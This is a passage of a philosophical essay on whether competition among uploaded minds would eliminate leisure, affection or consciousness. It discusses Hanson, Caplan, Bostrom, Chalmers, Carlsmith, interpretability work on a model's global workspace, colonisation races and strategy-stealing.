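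Copying weakens even the argument that workers need rest to be productive, since an employer could run short-lived copies of a rested mind, as Shulman described. Suppose an upload rests for 16 hours, and 1,000 copies of it then each work for eight hours and end. Rest takes up 16 of the 8,016 hours of running time, or about 0.2 per cent. The share falls further if the employer uses the same saved state again the next day.

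An upload that works 12 hours in every 24 uses two hours of running time for each hour of work, and one that works eight hours uses three, while the copies in the example use barely more than one. This fits Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. He adds that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks. A worker that keeps its memories can therefore compete only if its experience makes each hour of its work worth two or three hours of a spur's. That is plausible for a manager or a scientist, but much less so for someone checking invoices.

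Rest takes up almost none of the total running time in this example, but each of the 1,000 copies remembers the same 16 hours off followed by a single day's work, so none of them need feel overworked. Still, it is hard to believe that 1,000 memories of one break are worth as much as 1,000 breaks, because only one break took place.

In a review of Hanson's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted that employers would go further. He expected them to suppress uploads' sexual desire and give them the equivalent of stimulants, until the workers thought only about the task in hand and could not fall in love.

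Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks raise output even among well-motivated workers. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to maintain. Hanson defends these points mainly for the early years of an upload economy and says he can't offer long-term assurances.

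An employer can get the refreshing effect of a break by starting a rested copy of an upload. But it can copy the results of a wandering mind or a long friendship only if some upload has lived long enough to have them. So selection would probably favour a small number of long-lived workers with something like a full life, and a great many short-lived copies of them.

### Whether employers would copy the docile

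The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks the forecast goes wrong at an earlier step. In a review on Econlib, he asked why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint and have hardly any personal life. He also asked why employers wouldn't motivate their uploads with threats of pain, hunger or sudden death.

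Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 19 usable verdicts, 12 of them against him, and attributed half of those 12 to Caplan's assumption that uploads would be robot-like.

Hanson's main answer is that the most productive people we know of are nothing like robots. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he accepts that uploads may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are, but he says working habits have already varied widely without making people unrecognisable. For example, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs between 1820 and 1850. He argues that threats of pain are useful mainly for routine physical labour, and that employers who want creativity or initiative do better with other incentives.

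In *The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan replies that research on motivation covers only workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Caplan argues that slave owners often used rewards as well as threats because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. An employer of copies, by contrast, could know what each copy was able to do. In another Bet On It post, Caplan suggests that the employer could create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then hold every later copy to the standard they reached.

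Hanson reviewed some research on slavery in *The Future of Slavery* and found little support for this picture. Owners used full control and frequent pain mostly for work like rowing galleys or picking cotton. In complex jobs, they tended to allow slaves more discretion and a share of what they earned. He found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves. In personality research, docility is part of a trait called passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism. Neurotic people tend to be less productive. Passive people also tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, and less open to experience, which matters more in some jobs than in others.

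This is better evidence than Caplan offers, but it doesn't settle the question. Correlations among ordinary workers show which traits go with high output on average, but an employer of copies needs only one person who is both brilliant and docile. If the two traits are only weakly related, a few such people must exist. According to *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, owners would have a reason to prefer them, since they would save the cost of frightening workers into compliance. That saving could be decisive where profit margins are very thin.

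*The Age of Em* points out, though, that owning a worker brings little profit when wages are low, and that supervision and punishment cost money. Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first uploads would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or victims of murder. But he concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job for which slavery was efficient, so uploads' reluctance to be slaves would not limit the supply.

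Neither of the economists, Caplan and Hanson, expects the minds that do most of the work to have much free time. Hanson does expect uploads to have marriages, friendships and religion, while Caplan thinks it silly to discuss their love lives at all.

### Whether competition could preserve affection and play

Competition might also preserve many human values. Selection produced affection, curiosity and a sense of fairness in ancestors who nearly always lived under Malthusian conditions, so hard competition doesn't always eliminate them.

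Competition can preserve many types rather than favour only one. Plankton species compete fiercely for the same sunlight and nutrients, in an ocean that looks much the same for miles, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Energy used for one ability is unavailable for another, so species specialise. Each new species also creates openings for others that eat it, infest it or live on its waste. Rivals gain more by adapting to exploit a very common type than a rare one, which puts the common type at a disadvantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common it is. It can preserve many types indefinitely.

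Several human drives have plausible uses in a competitive world. Affection and friendship help individuals find partners who will support them in bad times. Play and curiosity lead them to explore and find better ways of doing things. Anger deters cheating. Even envy may help, by turning the group against a member who is becoming too powerful. Many other mammals show something like these drives, which suggests they are not an accident of human history. Societies refine them into ideas such as kindness, duty and justice, and teach those ideas to children because they help large groups cooperate.

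On this account, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and digital minds could undermine all six of the main ones.

| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | How digital minds could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any single member | One mind or family of copies becomes stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from working together | Trade pays better than fighting | Long-lived minds that each want only one thing have little to trade |
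| A need to prevent cheating | Trust, anger and fairness keep cheats in check | Minds that can read each other's thoughts no longer need these feelings |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats suffer for it in later dealings | A copy that ends within an hour has no later dealings, although its clan does |
| Good communication | Partners can make and adjust agreements | Minds that share thoughts directly may merge, leaving no separate partners |
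| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" are cheaper than calculating every case | A mind with enough computing power can work out exactly when betrayal pays |

Some of these changes could increase cooperation. Minds with perfect memories and no way to lie might rarely betray one another. But they would have less use for loyalty or forgiveness, so a more cooperative world could still contain less of what we value.

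Critics of this argument doubt that competition would preserve anything we would recognise. Evolution can solve the same problem in different ways, as the legs of crabs and mice show, and after long selection the drives that hold a society of uploads together might be just as different from ours. A coalition of powerful minds might also be kind only to its own members. Humans cooperate well with others of similar strength but have often treated weaker species badly.

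Usefulness also doesn't guarantee survival, because something else may be more useful. Art and science can help a mind find patterns, but a mind that wanted only to find patterns could do better by generating data with a simple pattern in it and then "discovering" that pattern. A clever enough mind can explore without curiosity and cooperate without affection, by working out when each is worthwhile. But a mind that cooperates only for gain could abandon its allies once they stopped being useful. Most people would not call that friendship, even if it might look like friendship for years.

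People who find the case for competition persuasive accept that it doesn't always produce goodness, but they argue that it can and that it did in human evolution. They also doubt that relaxing competition would do better, because values that nothing selects for may drift. If so, a steward that only removed the pressure to work might not preserve play and affection either.

Sociability seems more likely than leisure to survive selection for work. A team whose members like each other may well outperform one whose members don't, and Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together. It is much harder to see why competition would favor free time that doesn't make anyone better at anything.

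### Whether such lives would be bad

Hanson thinks most uploads would find their lives worth living, and he counts this heavily in their world's favour. They would be poor, but they need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion. Poverty would carry less shame than it does now, because nearly everyone would be poor. He also says productive people tend to be happier. Alexander sees almost nothing of value in an upload with no interests outside work. Hanson replies that many of the people we admire most are workaholics, including Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time.

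Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, but if they are, he expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish", according to his summary on Econlib. Hanson had written that readers should remember how normal subsistence wages have been, for animals as well as people. Caplan answers that no parent would feel better on hearing this about their own child. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) similarly reports that people living in poverty don't share some outsiders' romantic view of it. However, hunger and disease are part of what makes human poverty miserable, and an upload might have neither.

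A subsistence wage is also different from a life barely worth living. The contract lawyer in the previous section accepted copies until the wage fell to the lowest level at which she thought life worthwhile. If her minimum is 40 a month and hardware costs 30, copying stops at 40, and her copies find life only just worth living. If her minimum is 25, the wage can't stay below 30, because nobody can run on less. Her copies then earn five more than they need to be glad they exist. Selection for people who are content with little could therefore produce a population that is very poor and fairly happy. (Whether a steward should defer to contentment of this kind is a separate question.)

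Philosophers disagree about how to value such a population. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, so a great many modest lives can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Derek Parfit pointed out that, for any large and happy population, the total view ranks some far larger population higher even though its members have lives barely worth living. He called this the "repugnant conclusion". Some philosophers accept it, while others reject the total view because of it. One alternative is to rank populations by average welfare, but this makes it wrong to add happy people who are slightly below the average, and good to add miserable people to a population that is even more miserable.

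Even the total view doesn't automatically favour the crowded world, because both ways of life draw on the same resources. If a civilisation has resources R, and each life costs c and contains welfare w, there can be R/c lives, and total welfare is

V = R·w / c.

Suppose R, the total resources available, is one million units. A life with plenty of leisure uses 20 units and contains 100 units of welfare, so R supports 50,000 such lives, with a total welfare of five million. A working life uses one unit, so R supports a million of them. This more crowded world is better if each life contains six units of welfare, for a total of six million, and worse if each contains four. Competition favours whatever produces the most copies from given resources, and nothing in that process maximises welfare per unit of resources.

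If Caplan is right about punishment, w could even be negative, and every additional copy would make things worse. On the total view, then, how employers would treat uploads matters more than how much free time the uploads would have.

Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster even if playful, conscious minds survived in undiminished numbers, because their competitors would have consumed space, sunlight and matter that the playful minds could have put to more meaningful use. In the example, if each working life contains only a tenth of a unit of welfare, the crowded world has a total of 100,000 where five million was possible, a loss of 98 per cent. At four units the loss is 20 per cent, and at six there is none. So on the total view, his verdict depends on how much welfare hard-working lives contain. Someone who values love and art for more than the welfare they bring could agree with him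 regardless of the totals.

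## Whether consciousness could be selected away

The workers in the all-work scenario at least experience their work. In Bostrom's other scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", civilisation is rich and busy, but nobody in it feels anything.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Much of the dispute is over whether a mind can be highly intelligent without it.

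### How the outsourcing would go

Bostrom's scenario starts with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Engineers gradually learn to isolate single faculties of an uploaded mind, such as arithmetic, as modules and connect them to modules taken from other minds. Modules work together better if they follow a common standard, so the market rewards standard ones, and some modules specialise in translating between standards.

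An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module when required and stop running its own. It next hires a professional language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and manages its affairs better than it could itself. Some uploads would rather keep doing these things themselves as a hobby, but that costs more than buying the service, so they become less competitive.

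When wages barely cover upkeep, even a small saving speeds up copying. Suppose an upload earns 100 a month and costs 90 to run. If it replaces a faculty costing 5 with a rented one costing 1, it has 14 a month to spend on copies instead of 10, so its line multiplies 40 per cent faster.

The end result might be single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds of roughly human complexity with an alien design. Bostrom worries that none of these would be conscious. People already live among complex things that they value only as tools. A corporation contains conscious people but presumably has no feelings of its own, and nobody thinks it wrong to erase a piece of code. A civilisation made up entirely of things without consciousness would be an "uninhabited society", with enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious.

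Put as an argument, the scenario needs all of the following to be true:

1. Unconscious machinery can do the work that conscious minds do.
2. It can do that work more cheaply.
3. Each small step towards it pays whoever takes the step.
4. Nothing in the competition brings consciousness back once it has gone.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have established any of this. He says human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology, and that he sees no compelling reason to be confident otherwise.

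### Why a faithful copy would probably be conscious

If a computer could never be conscious, consciousness would disappear at the moment of uploading, before selection had done anything. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument against this. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

He defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has the same kind of experiences. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. To specify it, one lists the parts, the states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs.

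Chalmers argues by contradiction. Suppose a silicon duplicate of someone's brain works exactly as the brain does but experiences nothing. Surgeons could then turn the person into the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to its inputs just as the neuron did. The person's behaviour would therefore never change, but their experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way.

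Consciousness might disappear all at once as chips replace neurons. Replacing a single neuron would then end a whole field of experience, and surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

If consciousness did not vanish suddenly at some point in the series, it would fade. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, halfway through the series, watching a basketball game. Joe says and believes that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that experience never faded, in which case the duplicate is conscious too.

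John Searle, another philosopher, suggested that such a patient might realise he was going blind and be horrified to hear his own voice say that he could see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this new thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did. Some real patients deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't.

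A sceptic has a better reply. Someone who distrusts what the silicon duplicate says about its experiences has no obvious reason to trust Joe, half of whose brain is the same silicon. This seems right to me as a limit on the argument's force, 

though Chalmers himself offers it only as a case for plausibility and says that proof is generally unavailable on this subject.

If the argument works at all, it also applies to ordinary computers. Chalmers imagines tiny operators replacing the neurons and then combining their tasks, until a single operator does all the work and keeps written records of every component's state. That is close to how a processor would run an upload. However, Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only neurons and similar cells can realise the organisation that consciousness requires. If only such cells can do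 this, no computer could run a faithful upload.

A companion argument concerns what experiences are like. If a silicon circuit produced blue where the neurons it replaced produced red, someone could install both and flip a switch between them. The person's experience would alternate between red and blue, but they would notice nothing, even while paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe. If he is right to doubt it, an upload's pleasures would still feel like pleasures.

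### Why a redesigned mind lacks this protection

Chalmers's principle applies only while the organisation stays the same. An upload that deletes its own arithmetic functions and rents someone else's has changed its organisation, so the principle can't be used to determine whether it is still conscious. The change need not have ended its experience, since people gave up mental arithmetic for calculators without becoming any less conscious.

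But Joe's case was hard to believe because his experience faded while his abilities stayed exactly the same. Chalmers readily accepts that experience can fade when abilities change too, as when someone falls asleep. An upload that replaces its faculties one by one changes its abilities, so its experience could fade in this ordinary way.

If Chalmers is right, unaltered copies of a conscious person are also conscious, however overworked they are. The risk of losing consciousness therefore comes from redesigning them in the ways that competition rewards.

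### Whether unconscious work is cheaper

Selection can remove traits that no longer help with reproduction. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala describes an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman gave viral RNA the raw materials for copying itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, because shorter strands copied themselves faster. Fish that live in dark caves similarly lose their sight over generations.

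These cases show what happens to a trait that is both costly and useless. Consciousness might be neither.

The best evidence that work can be done without consciousness comes from people. A learner driver has to think about every gear change, while an experienced driver changes gear better and can do it mid-conversation. In blindsight, patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess the location of objects there better than chance. Some visual processing evidently continues without any awareness that the patient can report.

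This evidence has gaps. The driver needed attention to learn the skill, and needs it again when a child runs into the road. Guessing better than chance is far short of seeing. The human cases therefore suggest that people can perform familiar tasks unconsciously and with little effort, but they provide much less evidence about learning new ones.

### What consciousness may be for

Several theories give consciousness a function, and if one of them is true, a competitor without consciousness would need another way to perform that function. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most developed of these theories, global workspace theory, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation.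 Sometimes the brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them through a "global workspace", so that any of them can use it. Dehaene and Naccache think this ability evolved so that the processors could combine their expertise on unfamiliar tasks. In their view, becoming conscious of something simply means that it enters this workspace.

Information takes about a quarter of a second to enter the workspace, and most estimates put the capacity of human working memory at only three or four items. A competitor would have good reason to remove this bottleneck if it could.

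Consciousness may be hard to do without, because some kinds of learning seem to require it. In conditioning experiments, an animal or person learns that one stimulus, such as a tone, predicts another, such as a puff of air. If the two overlap, they can learn this without awareness. Dehaene and colleagues report that if a gap of a second or two separates the stimuli, learning requires conscious access, apparently because the learner has to keep the tone in mind until the puff arrives.

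This theory creates a difficulty for the outsourcing scenario, because a market of separate modules, like a brain of isolated processors, needs something to combine their work when a job is new. Outsourcing might then move the workspace instead of abolishing it, perhaps leaving one workspace for a colony of a million modules. But companies already combine the work of specialists through contracts, prices and memos, and few people think companies are conscious, so the need for coordination doesn't guarantee that whatever does the coordinating is conscious.

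Other theories tie consciousness to self-modelling. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state. On attention schema theory, people report having experiences because their brains contain a simplified model of their own attention. Minds that have to recognise the limits of their knowledge and catch their own mistakes would probably need a self-model of this kind, and selection would preserve it as long as it was useful.

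Experience might instead depend on what a mind is made of and contribute nothing to how well it works. Selection could not then act on experience directly, but it would still favor whichever designs, conscious or unconscious, happened to run on hardware that used less power. Consciousness would survive or disappear by accident, which is hardly reassuring, but there would be no general reason to expect unconscious work to be cheaper.

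### A workspace that nobody designed

Evidence from language models bears on whether competition would remove a workspace or produce one. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), the paper on which Dehaene and Naccache were commenting. The researchers looked inside the large language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that it was ready to put into words, whether or not it did. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity made the model more likely to produce that word, then or later, on average across a thousand prompts. These patterns accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer.

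These patterns did more than prepare the model to speak. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the pattern for "Spanish" became active, and the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "French". When asked about the passage, the model said that it was in French and gave the franc as the relevant country's old currency. But when the model continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the whole workspace, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

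In another experiment, researchers gave the model a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. Disabling the early workspace pattern for "France" barely affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the researchers told it to name a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as it did with the pattern intact. The workspace seemed to matter most when the model had to override its automatic response.

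These results support both sides. Most of the model's processing bypassed the workspace, which suggests that much useful work doesn't need one. But flexible reasoning did depend on the workspace, which nobody had designed. It was already present in a version of the model trained only to predict text, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems converge on this arrangement when they face the right demands. But conscious people wrote most of that text, so the model may have acquired a workspace partly by imitating people who have one. A system trained without human writing would be a better test.

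The findings don't settle whether the model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Loops of activity sustain the workspace in the brain, whereas a language model passes signals through its layers in one direction for each piece of text it produces. Dehaene and Naccache believe that consciousness consists entirely of the right functions and see many of its ingredients in the model, but they note that it has no body or lasting memory of events. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models yet from research on their internal mechanisms, but remain "very uncertain" about experience itself.

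If a workspace is enough for experience, the model is evidence that optimisation tends to create conscious minds. If it isn't, the model may be evidence that a machine can have the useful functions of consciousness without the experience, as the outsourcing scenario requires.

### Whether advanced minds would outgrow it

The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that a superintelligence might have no use for consciousness. People tend to use conscious attention for tasks that are new and need slow deliberation, and they do those tasks without it once they have mastered them. A superintelligence might already have expert knowledge in almost every field. If hardly anything were new to it, it might do everything without conscious attention, the way adults tie their shoelaces.

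Carlsmith raises the possibility that competition would not eliminate consciousness. He compares the feared loss to a demanding job cutting its workers' holidays to the minimum, but asks whether consciousness can be cut in the same way. Any agent that can model itself and the world and reflect on its own states may be conscious to some degree. Even agents with locust-like values might then be conscious, since they would need these abilities to build spaceships and solve new problems. He regards the question as open.

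Novelty is unlikely to run out under competition, because rivals keep inventing new tactics, and this counts against the strongest version of Schneider's argument. But because skills can be copied, very few minds need to deal with each novelty. Suppose a team of uploads spends a year learning a new trade, and engineers turn what it learned into an automatic module and run a million copies. Only the original team would have consciously experienced the trade. Consciousness might survive among researchers and strategists but disappear from nearly all other work, which would be a very large loss, though short of extinction.

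Gurnee and colleagues' results also suggest that flexible reasoning can occur without a self. The version of their model trained only on text had a workspace but no settled point of view, and the perspective of a particular assistant appeared only after further training. Carlsmith's suggestion concerns agents that reflect on themselves, but an economy might get much of its flexible reasoning from systems that don't.

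### Whether each step pays, and whether anything reverses it

Outsourcing might stop early because, as Bostrom accepts, an arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. Buying parts separately would then cost more than it saved, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. Companies keep some work in-house for similar reasons. This would protect human-like minds from piecemeal replacement, but only while it remained difficult for engineers to design a different kind of mind from scratch.

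Outsourcing labour does no harm by itself. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Similarly, an upload could spend its days playing the piano while unconscious modules do all its work.

But running the pianist costs money. Suppose the executive module offers to pause its owner for half of each month and invest the savings. An owner who cares mainly about growth might accept, and later agree to a longer pause. Lines whose owners accepted would multiply faster than lines whose owners refused. Eventually, nearly all the wealth might belong to owners who were rarely running, although none of them had decided to stop existing.

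If uploads lost consciousness, competition would not restore it unless it gave them an advantage. A saved file could preserve a complete conscious mind at little cost, whereas cave fish have no backup of the eyes they lost. Someone would still have to want to run the file and be able to afford the hardware. Bostrom suggests that uploads could make safety pacts before changing themselves. An upload might appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with authority to undo the change within some period if the copy judged that the change was for the worse. Such a pact could protect consciousness only if the overseer could tell that consciousness had been lost.

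### What a steward could detect

A steward could easily check whether a copy was identical to the original file. If Chalmers is right and the original was conscious, an identical copy would be conscious too. There is no accepted test for whether a redesigned mind is conscious.

Asking an upload if it is conscious would be of little use. An upload that had outsourced its speech to a language module might describe a sunset beautifully whether or not anyone was experiencing it, because the module's function is to produce good descriptions.

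A steward could learn more by examining a mind's internal processes. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed their model's workspace, the model's descriptions of its own stream of thought no longer read like descriptions of experience. Similar methods could show whether another mind's reports about itself depend on a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache also propose giving machines the tests that researchers use on patients. One uses sequences of sounds. Even in sleep or coma, the brain can predict a sound from the one just before it, but noticing a break in the pattern of a whole sequence depends on consciousness. Another adapts the conditioning experiments, using sequences of words in which the first word determines the last. In preliminary results, suppressing Claude's workspace impaired its ability to complete a sequence when other words separated the first and last, but not when the two were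 adjacent.

Researchers can trust such tests in humans because they can compare people who are awake with people who are asleep, anaesthetised or in a coma. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that suppressing a language model's workspace would produce anything comparable. A faithful upload could undergo simulated anaesthesia, so the tests should carry over to it fairly well. Their results would mean less the further a mind's design departed from the human one.

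Competition would make the tests even less reliable. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for them. Afterwards, concepts such as honesty appeared in its workspace even when nobody interrupted, and its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The training had changed the model's internal states by changing what it would say if asked. If a steward subsidised minds that showed the internal signs of consciousness, companies could presumably train those signs into their products, and selection would favour whichever design passed the tests at the lowest cost.

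Mistakes in either direction would be serious. A steward with a lax test might fill a civilisation with empty machinery and believe that it was inhabited. One with a strict test might treat beings that can suffer as equipment. (Whether unconscious successors could have wishes that count is a separate question.)

The steward would have the best evidence when a mind was about to change itself, because it could keep the original and compare it with the altered version. It could check whether the altered mind still had a workspace, still modelled itself, and still used both when it described its experiences. If the steward waited until a thousand such changes had accumulated, the only original left to compare might be a human upload that shared almost no components with the altered mind.

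## Competition that harms everyone and competition that defeats some values

An upload may give up its leisure, or outsource part of its mind, only because its rivals will do so if it doesn't. If the rivals are also reluctant, all of them would welcome a rule that stopped everyone, but no rule will suit them all if one of them likes where the competition is heading. Carlsmith thinks people too often treat these two cases as a single problem, and he names Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* as an example.

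### Two races compared

Competition is negative-sum, in Carlsmith's sense, when it leaves every party worse off than some available alternative would. In an arms race, for example, two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other's, although both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. But competition can also put some values at a disadvantage without harming everyone, as when one party loses and its rival has no wish to change the outcome.

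Two hypothetical powers, A and B, are settling unclaimed territory. Each can hold back and preserve the resources it finds, or race ahead and burn them for speed. The scores in the table are invented. Each power's scores measure how good the outcome is by its own values, so A's scores can't be added to B's.

| What the powers do | B wants resources to use later | B wants growth for its own sake |
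|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 2 |
| A holds back, B races | A 1, B 9 | A 1, B 9 |
| A races, B holds back | A 9, B 1 | A 9, B 1 |
| Both race | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 6 |

Without an agreement, both powers race in either column, because each scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. If B wants resources to use later, holding back together would give each power a score of 8 instead of 3.

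A promise alone to hold back wouldn't be enough, because whoever broke it would score 9. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should put large sums in escrow as security for their compliance. If each power deposits something worth 3 points and forfeits it by racing, a power that races gets 6 instead of 9, so it does better to keep the agreement.

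If B wants growth for its own sake, an agreement to hold back would cut its score from 6 to 2. Escrow and inspections can make an agreement reliable, but B wouldn't want one. No other row is better for both powers than the last row.

Carlsmith sees some virtue in refusing to join a race that harms everyone, since restraint may help the others to stop. But restraint only gives more territory to a rival that wants growth for its own sake.

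Competition can harm everyone even when they all have the same values. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want conscious, playful minds to exist in the distant future. Each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else and these minds disappear, although everyone would have preferred that they all pay into a conservation fund.

### Hanson's race through space

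*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a colonisation race that lasts long enough for selection to shape the colonists. They send "seeds" to "oases", such as star systems, where each successful seed grows into a colony that then launches more. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an oasis keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights in empty star systems against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonies differ in their values, or can change them, and that nobody controls them all.

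Let R be the resources a colony can spend on seeds when it launches them, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. The expected number of surviving seeds is then

G = R / (C·A).

A colony that waits longer has more resources to use but loses time. One that sends its seeds further before they land covers more ground per generation but loses more of them on the way. The colonists at the front of the expansion are those who can sustain the highest average speed, counting stops, while keeping G at 1 or more, because a line whose G stayed below 1 would die out.

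Hanson's main result is that G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, is exactly 1 at the front. If two seeds from each colony survived on average, some descendants could launch a little earlier, accept fewer survivors and pull ahead. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until no colony had spare survivors to give up for speed. A colony might therefore launch a trillion seeds so that one could land.

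Colonists would also give up a great deal for tougher seeds. If the danger is constant along the route, halving it reduces A to its square root. A million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough, are then as good as a trillion plain ones.

Most colonised space would eventually lie far behind the front. Hanson expects colonists there to keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks mostly untouched. Resources that support rapid growth would be gone, but much starlight and matter might remain. He says he has not modelled coordination between colonies, or slower waves of colonists with different preferences who might use what the first wave left.

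Carlsmith uses this race as an example of negative-sum competition, in which every party would prefer to go slower. That may be true at the start, but in Hanson's model, selection eventually produces frontier colonists who most value whatever keeps them at the front and who would no longer want a speed limit. A race can therefore start with the scores in the table's first column and end with those in the second.

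Any agreement would therefore have to come while most competitors still regretted the race. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Agents with good values might not need a treaty if they could compete equally well without one. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they can copy any rival's methods and so have no inherent disadvantage. The name comes from the mathematics of games, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano helped popularize it in discussions of advanced AI. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Both gather resources, form alliances and defend their territory in the same ways, and differ only in whether they end up making happy minds or paperclips.

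The possibility of postponing play directly challenges Bostrom's all-work scenario, in which the playful upload falls behind because it plays now. If it put off all its play, it could copy itself as fast as a rival that never wanted to play. But postponing play helps only if the competition eventually ends.

Competition for space might end once every reachable galaxy has an owner. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and ships from Earth could probably reach only those within a few billion light-years. A patient civilisation could expand at close to full speed until all the reachable galaxies were owned, and only then turn to creating good lives. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says that Christiano elaborated it in 2013.

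Carrying that plan might slow a colonising ship by only one part in a trillion, because the ship would need an AI, star maps and an enormous technical library anyway. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars. Error-correcting codes could protect the instructions from copying mistakes.

A larger difference in speed could still be decisive. If the patient civilisation starts d light-years ahead and its rival is faster by a fraction f, the rival catches up after the patient civilisation has travelled

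d / f light-years.

If the patient civilisation has a lead of ten light-years, a rival that is faster by one part in a trillion catches up after ten trillion light-years, much further than anyone could go. A rival that is one per cent faster catches up after a thousand light-years. In a race of ten billion light-years, a rival needs to be faster by one part in a billion to draw level by the end. The argument therefore depends on whether a rival can gain even a tiny amount of speed by methods that the patient civilisation won't copy.

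The patient civilisation would copy some wasteful methods. Early in the race, burning one galaxy for speed might win it many more. Later there would be fewer left to win, so it would stop burning galaxies, and it would have no reason to burn the last one it reached.

It would also need a large share of the frontier at the start and enough self-control to follow the plan for billions of years. Assadi doubts we can count on people to give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future. A civilisation that spends a billion years rewarding expansion might also come to love expansion for its own sake. Error-correcting codes would not prevent this change if it came from learning.

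### Where copying a rival would fail

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. A good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when its rival is willing to. The most competitive strategy may also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and an agent that copied it would create the harm it wanted to prevent. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but he considers that weak evidence about all possible political systems.

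Good agents may have extra costs too. If they care about frail biological humans, they must protect them, and an enemy can threaten those humans. They may also spend more on ensuring that their successors share their values. If an upload earns 100 a month and its upkeep is 90, it has 10 left for making copies, and checks costing 2 a month reduce that by a fifth. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the checks and experiment freely with new designs.

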